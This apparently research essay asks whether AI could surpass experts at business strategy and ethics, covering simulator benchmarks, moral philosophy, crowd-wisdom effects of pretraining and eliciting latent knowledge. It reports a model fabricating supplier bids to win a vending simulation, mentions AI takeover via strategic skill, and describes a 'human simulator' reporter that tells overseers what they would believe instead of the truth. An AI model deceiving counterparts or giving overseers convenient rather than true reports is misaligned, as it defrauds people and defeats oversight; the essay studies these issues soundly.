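Gooen, who builds tools for decision analysis, thinks AI could become good at such questions. He also suggests that improving a company's overall strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%, because so much depends on execution and on advantages such as a monopoly. An effect that small would be very hard to detect, and one company's success is almost no evidence about its strategist. Suppose researchers gave AI advice to a random half of a group of companies, and profits varied for other reasons with a standard deviation of 20%. Each half would need about 12,800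 companies for a difference of 0.5% to reach two standard errors.

### Games with bluffing and alliances

Some games require fairly rich strategy and still have a perfect check. In Stratego, two players command armies whose pieces the opponent can't identify, so bluffing matters. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. It won 84% of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on a gaming site, which put it among the site's top three players of all time.

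DeepNash could ignore how people play because Stratego has only two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a strategy, called a Nash equilibrium, that no opponent can beat on average, and self-play can come close to it.

Diplomacy has seven players, who negotiate in private and then all move at once. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. With six opponents, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player, and agents that learn only from one another can settle on conventions that human players don't share. Meta's Cicero, from 2022, therefore learned from records of human games as well as from self-play. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

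The rules of Diplomacy determine who won, but Cicero needed human data to learn how people bargain and when an ally is likely to betray them. Cicero fits the thesis better than DeepNash does, because it learned part of its skill by imitating people even though the game had a verifier. Business and politics are more like Diplomacy than Stratego, because a plan's success depends on what many other people decide to do.

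### Running a simulated company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests AI agents on something closer to real management by putting them in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer this from cancellations, sales records and social media posts. The score is the company's cash at the end, and a run stops early if the company goes bankrupt.

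Sixteen models had three runs each. Some of the results were:

| Manager | Final cash in the best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| A set of simple rules | $15.76 million | (none reported) |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 of 3 |
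| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

Thirteen of the 16 models never finished a run with more than the $1 million they started with. The simple rules, which beat all 16 models, keep prices fixed, concentrate on a few groups of customers and adjust computing capacity to recent use. But Chen and colleagues chose those rules by trying many settings in the simulator and keeping the best. They could replay the 500 days as often as they liked, which neither the models nor a real manager could do. The comparison therefore shows the value of replay more than the weakness of the models. Even the rules earned far less than the $2.2 billion that Chen and colleagues loosely estimate is possible.

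GPT-5.6 Sol's runs also show how little a single outcome reveals about a manager's ability. All three runs used the same random seed, which keeps chance events in the simulator much the same. Two ended in bankruptcy around day 190, and the third made more than $10 million. An investor in a real company would have seen only one of these outcomes and might have judged the manager hopeless or brilliant based on it.

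### What a simulator can certify

A good result in a simulator shows that a strategy works under the simulator's rules. Chen and colleagues wrote almost all of their simulator's rules as explicit formulas. For example, a customer subscribes if the product is better than the minimum that customer accepts at that price. They used formulas partly because in an older test, Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, and an agent can persuade it with unrealistic promises.

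Explicit rules are harder to fool, but they contain their designers' theory of business. In CEO-Bench, simulated competitors are slower to copy improvements aimed at one group of customers than improvements for everyone. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on targeted improvements and Grok 4.20 spent 11%, so Fable made better use of this rule. Whether a real software company should do the same depends on whether real competitors behave that way, which further runs can't show. Training in the simulator could not correct the designers' theory, but it could make a model better than them at working out what follows from it, much as chess programs play better than the people who programmed the rules.

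The choice of score also matters. CEO-Bench gives no credit for customers remaining on the last day. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol gradually reduced its customer base to zero by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached zero earlier. That may be a sensible way to maximise cash by day 500, but the owners of a real company would usually want the business to continue.

A simulator can also reward conduct that nobody wants. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version of the vending test, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and the score is an average over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 in a competitive run of the test and fabricated supplier bids. The final balance counts money made by lying the same as any other money, whereas a real supplier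 might check the bids, remember the lie or sue.

If these simulators measured general management skill, the same models should do well in both. Andon Labs, which created Vending-Bench, showed a chart of results at the conference AI Engineer (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 finished first, followed by GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In CEO-Bench, the first three came in the same order, but Fable finished ahead of them all, with about 180 times as much cash as Opus 4.7. The settings differed, and small samples like these are noisy. Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol also both did worse in CEO-Bench when they ran inside their makers' own coding tools, so the software around the model matters too. Still, a reversal this large is a reason not to take success in one simulator as proof of good business judgment.

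Real-world tests exist but are small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines, in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers. Futurism describes another trial, in which an agent ran a kiosk at a newspaper with a starting balance of $1,000. It bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. About half a year later, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, did well in the simulated version. Part of the difference must come from progress between models, so the two results don't show how much harder the real job is than the simulation.

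### Gooen's partial checks

Gooen thinks AI can improve at strategy without a perfect verifier. He points out that AI is improving at parts of programming that tests don't cover, such as writing simple code that other people can maintain. The human standard may also be lower than it looks. By his account, most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy, and companies probably promoted them for many other skills.

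His three stronger checks are having a model predict what particular experts would say about a strategic question after thinking it over, testing the model in strategy games such as Civilization 5, and scoring its forecasts. His lighter checks include looking for contradictions and factual errors, comparing the answers of larger and smaller models, and demanding detailed reasons for surprising claims.

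The first check could make a model as good as the experts are after a long discussion, but, as with human ratings, the model gets no credit for noticing something they all missed. Civilization has the same limits as any other simulator. Forecasting is the most promising of the three because forecasts can be checked against what happens, and good strategy depends on good forecasts. But a strategist also has to think of options worth forecasting, and most of those are never tried.

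The lighter checks, which work like a rubric, can rule out a plan that assumes a price cut and higher margins per sale without lower costs, but they can't identify the best of ten consistent and accurate plans.

In the discussion below the essay, Gooen suggests using future AI systems as judges. A model would recommend a strategy today, a trusted AI would grade it in ten years, and forecasters would predict that grade now. Developers could train on the prediction without waiting. As with training on market prices, this would not reward a model for an insight that the forecasters didn't share. The future judge would also have evidence only of how the chosen plan turned out. It might be much better than people are today at estimating how the alternatives would have turned out, but trusting its estimate would take the kind of judgment that the scheme is meant to produce.

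Another commenter is more worried about what happens if this works, since strategic skill might be the last thing an AI needs to take over the world. Gooen expects the skill to develop gradually, with limited gains at each stage. He would restrict such systems to giving advice.

### What "better than human" means in ethics

How a model could be better than people at ethics depends on what makes moral claims true. A *moral realist* holds that they are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, a model is better than people if more of its moral claims are true, even if everyone rejects its advice. A *constructivist* holds that moral truths are the results of a procedure, such as working out which rules people would agree to under fair conditions. A model would then be better than people if it made fewer mistakes in carrying out the procedure.

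An *anti-realist* denies that there are moral truths beyond people's own attitudes. (Many philosophers count constructivism as a form of anti-realism.) If anti-realists are right, no model can know more moral facts than people do, but a model can be better at working out what somebody's values imply. Carlsmith takes anti-realism seriously, and so writes of "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy. Teaching it to an AI might be more like raising someone in a culture than like teaching mathematics, and different people might want different results.

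Four partial checks are available, and their value varies with the view:

| Check | For a realist | For a constructivist | For an anti-realist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Exposes some false beliefs | Tests part of the procedure | Shows where a person's values conflict |
| Factual accuracy | Helps in applying true principles | Helps in applying agreed rules | Helps people act on their values |
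| Agreement with considered judgments | Is evidence only if those judgments are reliable | Tests the starting material | Tests knowledge of those people's values |
| Approval after reflection | Is evidence, but can mislead | Comes close to what "right" means | Comes close to what "better" means for that person |

Carlsmith's example is whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. Factual accuracy covers how much pain pigs feel and whether the experiments lead to treatments. Consistency matters if someone believes that only the capacity to suffer counts, that pigs can suffer as much as some humans, and that an experiment is acceptable on pigs but not on those humans. These beliefs can't all be true, but logic doesn't determine which one to give up. Someone who drops the first can still accept the experiments, while someone who changes the third might have to oppose them.

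Agreement with considered judgments is easy to measure but hard to interpret. A model that matched the opinions of respected citizens in ancient Athens would have accepted slavery. A milder form of this difficulty arises in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, a 2025 study that compared models with people on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Obeying the law raised a character's chance of being spared by about 80 percentage points for most GPT-4o models and 40 for people. Being young raised it by about 20 points for the models and 50 for people. These differences are errors if the aim is to copy human preferences, but if the aim is to improve on them, the scores don't indicate whether giving age less weight is progress.

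*Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted people's arithmetic answers would reproduce their mistakes. It also cites work in which language models got "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets while making basic moral errors.

Approval after reflection looks the most promising, at least for those who aren't moral realists. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, that if moral truth depends on our attitudes, it should be easier for AI to discover, because what we would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. In a modest version that is possible now, a model could state the probability that each of 500 people will approve of a decision after a month of reading and discussion, then receive a Brier score. That would be a real verifier, but a month is far short of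 ideal reflection, and the result may depend on which arguments people met first. If the model also chose the reading, it could improve its score by persuading people to respond as it had predicted.

For a realist, such a score would measure only what people come to believe. Realists may prefer a plan that Bentham's Bulldog attributes to Carl Shulman. Developers would build several very capable systems that reason by different rules, for instance in how they weigh intuition against simplicity. They would find out which system does best on questions with known answers, then ask that system moral questions. The hope is that methods of reasoning, and not only skills, transfer from questions with known answers to moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that moral knowledge may require the right starting intuitions as well as good reasoning. If it does, two systems with equally good records in physics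 could reach different moral conclusions, and those records wouldn't show which system to believe.

### Ratings of moral advice

The best-known comparison with an expert is *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from his *New York Times* column, "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they considered the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such studies should be treated with some skepticism, given how difficult the column's questions are.

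The Decoder's headline leaves out the word "perceived", which is the important one. These ratings are human preferences, so the second step of the thesis applies. Suppose one adviser gives the conventional answer to all 50 dilemmas. A second gives it to 40 and a wiser but unfamiliar answer to the other ten. If raters prefer familiar answers, the wiser adviser gets the lower average. (GPT-4o's advice may still have been better than Appiah's. The ratings can't rule that out either.)

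Style is another possible cause. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and they rated GPT-4's higher than people's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the ratings to stylistic language. It also notes that the human answers came from undergraduates, so the study did not show GPT-4 outperforming experts.

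Researchers can reduce the effect of style. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot in which researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate and asked people with experience of ethical decisions which advice was more useful. The comparison is fairer, but usefulness is still the reader's opinion. For a constructivist or an anti-realist, a better test would be to ask the people who had the dilemmas what they thought of the advice a year after following it. A realist would still need a reason to treat their approval as evidence that the advice was right.

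### Dai's worry about philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on cryptocurrency, thinks the problem extends to philosophy in general. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. Unlike in mathematics, where a proof can end a debate, every philosophical argument can meet a counterargument, and there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough to settle the question. Dai compares this to a computer that can keep revising its answer and may eventually settle on the right one, but never signals that its current answer is final.

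Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in light of past debate. A model trained to judge philosophical arguments might capture the second part, and one could then search for the arguments it scores highest. But there is little data on the first part, and the third happens largely in people's heads, where it isn't recorded in any training set.

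In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares philosophy to hands in AI-generated images. Image generators at the time produced beautiful landscapes but drew hands with six fingers. Good examples of philosophy, like those of hands, are scarce and make up a small share of the training data. But anyone can see that a hand is wrong, and developers can photograph more hands, whereas they can't easily produce more good philosophy or tell whether a model is improving at it. Dai fears that AI will therefore advance science and technology faster than the wisdom to handle them. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, he was still discussing whether such a lag is inevitable.

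One critic replied that people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and wouldn't give it power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The critic added that economic policies can also seem good when they are bad, so philosophy may not need special treatment. Dai answered that a society can usually recover from a bad economic policy. He also expects developers to optimise AI systems for persuasion, which would make bad philosophy harder to notice.

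Models have improved at philosophy. Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog both rate current systems above most undergraduates, and Bentham's Bulldog puts them below doctoral students. This is some evidence against the strongest version of Dai's worry. But the worry is about work above the graders' own level, and undergraduate work is where teachers find it easiest to tell good from bad.

### How people could evaluate conceptual work

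Carlsmith is more hopeful that people can build tests. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he divides research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they can watch a number go up. In what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments and mathematics. The rest is *conceptual research*, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because experiments could test it.

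He considers humanity's record of evaluating such work weak, and suggests studying the methods of evaluation themselves by experiment:

- Researchers could hide recent results in string theory from a model, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach them.
- They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.
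- They could build a simulated civilisation, have people and models debate which policy would work there, and run it to find out.
- They could use narrow philosophical questions on which experts agree about the quality of an argument, even if they disagree about the conclusion.

If a method of debate or assistance reliably helped people in all of these cases, it would be reasonable to trust it somewhat more on questions without answers. This is a promising way to improve advice on strategy, where the same kinds of error probably recur. But whoever plants a mistake already understands why it is a mistake, so the test can't show whether the method would catch an error that no human has recognised. Past moral errors suggest that there may be many of these in ethics.

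A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objects that normal science depends on conceptual work more than Carlsmith allows. The commenter had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found very different numbers. Anyone using such measurements first has to work out whether the experiments measured the same thing. If the objection is right, automating science will be harder than it looks, but science will also provide an indirect check on conceptual judgment, because a model that interprets measurements badly will make predictions that fail. This check can miss ethical mistakes, since a model can give too little weight to a pig's pain and still predict accurately.

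## Whether pretraining can produce better judgment than its human sources

If automatic checks can't give a model better-than-expert judgment about strategy or ethics, the only possible source left under the thesis is pretraining. The first step of the thesis is that a model that imitates people is anchored to how well people perform, which is in some tension with the fifth step, where such a model must judge better than any of them. Both steps could still be true, because a model learns from millions of authors, and a crowd can get right what many of its members get wrong. Whether pretraining produces better judgment in this way depends mostly on how correlated the authors' mistakes are and on what their text records.

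### Errors that cancel

Suppose 101 people judge whether a company should accept a takeover offer, and each of them, independently, has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least 51 are right is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98,$$

so the majority is right about 98% of the time, although nobody has become any wiser.

Nearly all of this gain depends on the judges making their errors independently. Suppose the judges are right 60% of the time on average, but they share a misconception that affects one question in five. Each judge is right 40% of the time on those questions and 65% of the time on the others. The majority now gets nearly all of the unaffected questions right and about 2% of the affected ones, or 80% overall. On the affected questions it does much worse than a judge picked at random, and a bigger crowd would do even worse.

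By default, a pretrained model reproduces the mix of answers its sources give instead of picking the most common one. If 60% of authors answer a question correctly, a perfect predictor gives the right answer a probability of 60%, so an answer sampled from it is right no more often than a randomly chosen author's. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can't beat its best source if every source is equally likely to answer any given question, because its expected score is the average of theirs.

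The way out is the sampling *temperature* $\tau$, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely answers. In its usual form it turns each probability $p(y)$ into

$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

If a model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 60% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that probability to 69%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 98%. Near zero, the model always gives the most likely answer, which amounts to a majority vote among its sources.

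In ordinary prose, though, the vote is over words and not over opinions. If 60% of authors favour the takeover in a hundred different wordings and 40% reject it with the same stock phrase, a low temperature picks the stock phrase. (Sampling many answers and counting their conclusions avoids this.)

### Chess players who blunder differently

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small models to predict the text of game records from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. They gave the models no board, rules or player ratings. To rate each model, they had it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

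At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95%. At a temperature of 1, the models lost their advantage over the players they were trained on, as the proof predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player can play sensibly for 20 moves and then give away the queen. Other weak players would mostly have avoided that blunder, so the model assigns it a low probability.

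However, a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In positions that came up often, the moves in the data did become less varied as the rating limit rose. If this explanation is right, it counts against the thesis, which requires models to surpass the best strategists and moral thinkers, who presumably already avoid most of the careless mistakes that a vote removes. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

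A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), shows how far errors can cancel out when they are independent. It used text about fictional people, places and jobs, written on behalf of simulated experts who each had some of the facts wrong. A model trained on text from 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This is possible because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong answer. For each fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave a variety of wrong ones.

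Mistakes about business strategy don't scatter like this, because executives read the same books and study the same famous successes. In some years most of them believe in the same management trend. In ethics, whole societies have agreed on views that their descendants reject.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on English text from before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie with GPT-5.5 on twelve moral questions, including capital punishment, contraception and women in high political office. The two models gave opposite answers to ten of them. Talkie completed a sentence about interracial marriage with the word "unsuccessful", giving the reason that racial differences are hostile to harmony.

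Yakura and colleagues sampled talkie 25 times per question and used the side that most samples took, so their method was already a majority vote, and it produced the opinion that the sources shared. The ten out of twelve is not a rate for moral questions in general, because they picked contested topics, some of them because opinion had moved so far. Surviving text also over-represents literate and well-connected people.

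### Choosing the best source for each question

A model can also do better than a vote by giving more weight to people who know the subject. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, so each is right 70% of the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text on their own field, a model that reproduces the mixture is right $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.5=82\%$ of the time in both fields. Its overall accuracy is then higher than either expert's, without any change of temperature. If each wrote half the text in each field, the model would be right 70% of the time, and if each wrote most of the text on the other's field, it would do worse overall than either expert.

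Abreu and colleagues prove a general version for two sources, $a$ and $b$. The mixture can't beat both unless

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\big]>0,$$

where $r_a$ is how well source $a$ answers a given question, $g_a$ is the share of the text on that question that $a$ wrote, and the average runs over all questions. In words, people have to write more about the things they understand better. When this tendency was strong in their invented world, a model with enough experts to learn from became nearly perfect, even though each expert knew only 10%, or even 1%, of the facts.

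This probably explains much of why chatbots seem so knowledgeable. It should also help with the specialised parts of a strategic decision, such as tax law or the reliability of a supplier. But the condition is doubtful for strategy itself, because people publish for reasons other than being right. Investors have a motive to keep a working method private, and consultants often write books to sell theirs. Founders whose risks succeeded also write memoirs more often than founders who took the same risks and failed.

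In ethics it isn't clear how to measure $r$. The people a practice harms may understand it best, but they have often been the least able to publish. A model that only chooses among sources, however well, can't answer a question better than the best source did.

### Joining facts that nobody holds together

An engineer might know that a company buys a crucial part from a single factory, while a geologist on another continent knows that the factory stands on unstable ground. A model trained on what both have written could combine the two facts and infer that the company's supply is at risk, which neither of them knew.

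Abreu and colleagues ran a simple test of whether a model can combine knowledge from different experts. They divided the facts of an invented world among experts and asked questions that needed one fact from each of two experts. The training text included examples of combining facts only when the same expert knew both. A 1-billion-parameter model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly. Shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%. More varied wording in the training text raised the result to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate fact before answering raised it to over 60%.

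A model can learn two facts and still fail to connect them unless it reasons in writing. Training with verifiers strengthens this kind of reasoning.

By combining its sources' views on separate points, a model can also reach a correct conclusion that most of them reject. Suppose a merger will succeed only if customers stay, regulators approve and costs fall, and suppose all three will happen. Each of 101 judges has an independent 60% chance of being right about each point. A judge who reasons correctly supports the merger only if they believe all three, so each has a $0.6^3\approx22\%$ chance of supporting it, and a majority vote on the merger itself almost always rejects it. A model that takes the majority view on each point and then reasons from those views has about a $0.98^3\approx94\%$ chance of supporting the merger.

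This is the most promising route to better strategic judgment from pretraining. It still relies on errors about each point being independent, but someone who is optimistic about customers is probably also optimistic about costs. The conclusion must also follow from the points by simple logic, whereas most strategic decisions involve weighing them. In ethics, a model could combine a new finding about how fish feel pain with a principle from an old philosophy book. But, as in Carlsmith's pig example, logic wouldn't settle whether to accept the conclusion or give up the principle.

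### When prediction is harder than writing

Votes, sources and combinations all start from something that somebody already believed. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that pretraining can require a model to do more than draw on existing beliefs. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) describes a hypothetical web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Writing such a page is easy, because the author picks the primes first and multiplies them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor that number to predict the primes.

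Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Researchers run an experiment and write down what happened, while a model trained on their paper has to predict the results from the description of the methods. Similarly, a person can make a mistake without understanding it, but predicting exactly which mistake that person will make may require understanding both the subject and the person.

Yudkowsky is right that pretraining keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches the level of the people who wrote its training text, but that doesn't mean a model will improve beyond that level. Pretraining also rewards factoring large numbers, which Yudkowsky accepts that models won't learn to do. Some commenters on his post objected to its stronger claim that the pretraining task is harder than being a human. One pointed out that what a model achieves depends on its own limits, not on the best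 possible score.

The reward for foresight is also small. If an experiment has two equally likely outcomes, predicting the right one with certainty reduces the model's loss by 1 bit. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, the loss on a 300-token abstract is about 900 bits, so perfect foresight reduces it by roughly 0.1%. A model might gain more by learning the authors' favourite phrases. The small reward still adds up over millions of papers, and it depends on the actual results of experiments rather than on what anyone expected.

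Pretraining contains something like a verifier when the text records results, because training automatically scores the model's predictions against them. If the text records only opinions, even a perfect score shows only that the model can predict what people would say. The limit that the thesis places on reinforcement learning therefore also applies to pretraining.

Some writing about strategy records outcomes, and much of the rest is commentary. Newspapers report bankruptcies, failed mergers and lost wars, so a model trained to predict their text gets some practice at foreseeing such events. Writing about ethics has no equivalent of a results section, so predicting the next sentence of an essay on euthanasia means predicting what its author thought.

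Predicting text very well might still require philosophical skill. To predict how a philosopher will answer a new objection, it helps to know which answers are available, and perhaps which of them has a flaw the philosopher would notice. But pretraining rewards the model for predicting the answer the philosopher wrote, even when a better one existed.

### Knowing something and stating it

A model's output may not reflect the best judgment it can make. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of failed companies to recognise a plan that will run out of money. Someone gives it an investor letter describing such a plan and asks it to continue the letter. The best prediction is another optimistic paragraph, because the letter's author would write one. Lowering the temperature makes optimism even more likely, because it favours the most probable continuation. Yudkowsky compares the model to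 an actress who can play you convincingly because she can guess which mistakes you would make, even though she is less error-prone than you are.

Mediocre advice from a model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks better judgment. This also makes the thesis harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that the model has better judgment but nobody has found the right way to elicit it.

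Talkie may be a small example. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it predicts that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. Yet Levine and colleagues report that the model learned some details of that war and of the division of Germany from a few later documents that their date filter missed. It seems to have information that would have changed its forecast but not to use it.

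The old text also includes arguments for women's right to hold office and against the death penalty, which talkie presumably learned. A user could ask it to write as someone who made those arguments. But the user would first have to know which of the many dissenters of 1930 to choose, and most of them held views that have not since become accepted.

### Tests with hidden answers

The best evidence that pretraining can produce better judgment than individual experts have comes from neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) took abstracts published in a journal in 2023 and paired each with a version altered to give a substantially different result. The test was to pick the real one. The study took each model's choice to be the version its probabilities predicted better, without asking the model for an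 answer.

On 200 pairs of abstracts, the models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about a given item reached 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did as well as larger ones. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered result, so they were also using the background and methods. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

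Base models also did better than versions trained further for conversation. This fits the difference between what a model has learned and what it writes, because the extra training changes what the model tends to write and can apparently degrade what it learned from papers.

Still, this compares the models with individual experts. If experts' errors were independent, a majority vote of eleven experts, each 63.4% accurate, would be right about 82% of the time, which matches the models. Real experts share assumptions, so they would need a larger group or might never reach that accuracy. The models may only have done what a good committee could do. However, models and experts tended to find different questions hard. The correlation in difficulty was 0.75 between one model and another but only 0.15 between models and people. Models and experts could therefore correct some of each other's mistakes,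 while a vote among several models would add little.

Models also predict people's responses well. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, many of them published after its training data ended. An earlier working paper by Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, with accuracy that matched or exceeded that of human forecasters. A company could use such predictions to estimate how customers will react to a price rise. In ethics, a user could learn which argument will persuade people, which is different from learning which argument is right.

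Other results are less favourable. In *SciPredict* (2026), models correctly predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences 14% to 26% of the time, compared with about 20% for human experts. The models also lacked the experts' ability to judge when their predictions were reliable. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable. In strategy, this ability could matter more than a few points of accuracy, because a manager has to decide when to act on advice and when to gather more facts.

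*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to strategy, since it tested predictions of which advances in AI would happen, by what approach and when. People did better than GPT-4o on all three when given the same evidence, scoring 0.65 against 0.54 on dates. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the people answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip any event they recognised, but news they half remembered could still have helped them.

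None of these tests involved choosing a strategy or settling a moral question. Apart from the neuroscience study, they also provide little evidence about pretraining alone, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o had both received further training.

Models like talkie could provide cleaner tests, because their training data contains almost nothing from after the cutoff. The tests so far are crude. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events to measure surprise and recall in a similar model. Low surprise at a description of an event doesn't show that the model would have predicted it.

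Researchers could give such a model the options real companies faced in the 1930s and see whether it picks the ones that worked out, although they would know the outcome only of the option each company chose. For ethics, they could let the model reason at length about the twelve questions and see whether it moves toward the views of 2026. A moral realist could count that as better judgment only by assuming the views of 2026 are closer to the truth.

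## Eliciting judgment that no one can check

The thesis holds that better-than-expert judgment about strategy or ethics can come only from pretraining. If so, developers can't teach it and can only elicit it. Ratings and plain requests can both fail to bring it out, and developers can't tell from an answer whether the model could have given a better one.

Ajeya Cotra described this problem in 2021, using OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example. GPT-3 had learned from a vast amount of text about illness and could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But OpenAI had trained it to continue text, so it often answered as a random internet user would. Cotra asked how people who know less about medicine than a model does could get its best advice, and how they could tell they had it.

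Cotra proposed practising on tasks where somebody knows the answers. In a *sandwiching* experiment, the model is more capable at the task than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group trains the model with whatever tools the researchers can devise, and the more capable group only marks the result. For example, people who can't program might train a coding model, and programmers would then inspect its code. If similar tools worked in many fields and for groups of many skill levels, Cotra saw no particular reason why they should stop working once a model passed the best experts.

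This last step is an extrapolation, and readers gave reasons to doubt it. One compared sandwiching to a business owner who knows no law hiring a lawyer to write a contract, when the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. People have had this problem for centuries, yet an owner who was also an expert lawyer would usually still end up with a better contract. Another reader pointed out that people largely agree on how to judge medical advice but not ethics.

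### Reporting what a person would believe

A model can give a sensible answer that isn't its own best estimate. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then picks the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering.

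An obvious remedy is to train an extra part of the network, the *reporter*, to answer questions about what is really happening. People supply the training answers in easy cases, where they can see everything that matters. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- A *direct translator* finds the relevant facts in the system's own picture of the situation and puts them into human terms.
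- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video.

Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and people can't label those cases correctly. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator even scores better in training, because it reproduces the mistakes.

An adviser on strategy could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model's predictions imply that a price rise will drive away a company's best customers within three years. A direct translator would report this, but a human simulator would report what the company's directors would conclude from the documents they have, perhaps that the customers will stay. The directors would probably find the simulator's answer more convincing.

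Christiano and colleagues deliberately ask about plain facts, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Moral questions are harder to fit into this scheme because pretraining may have taught a model only what various people consider wrong, and a direct translator could then report only that.

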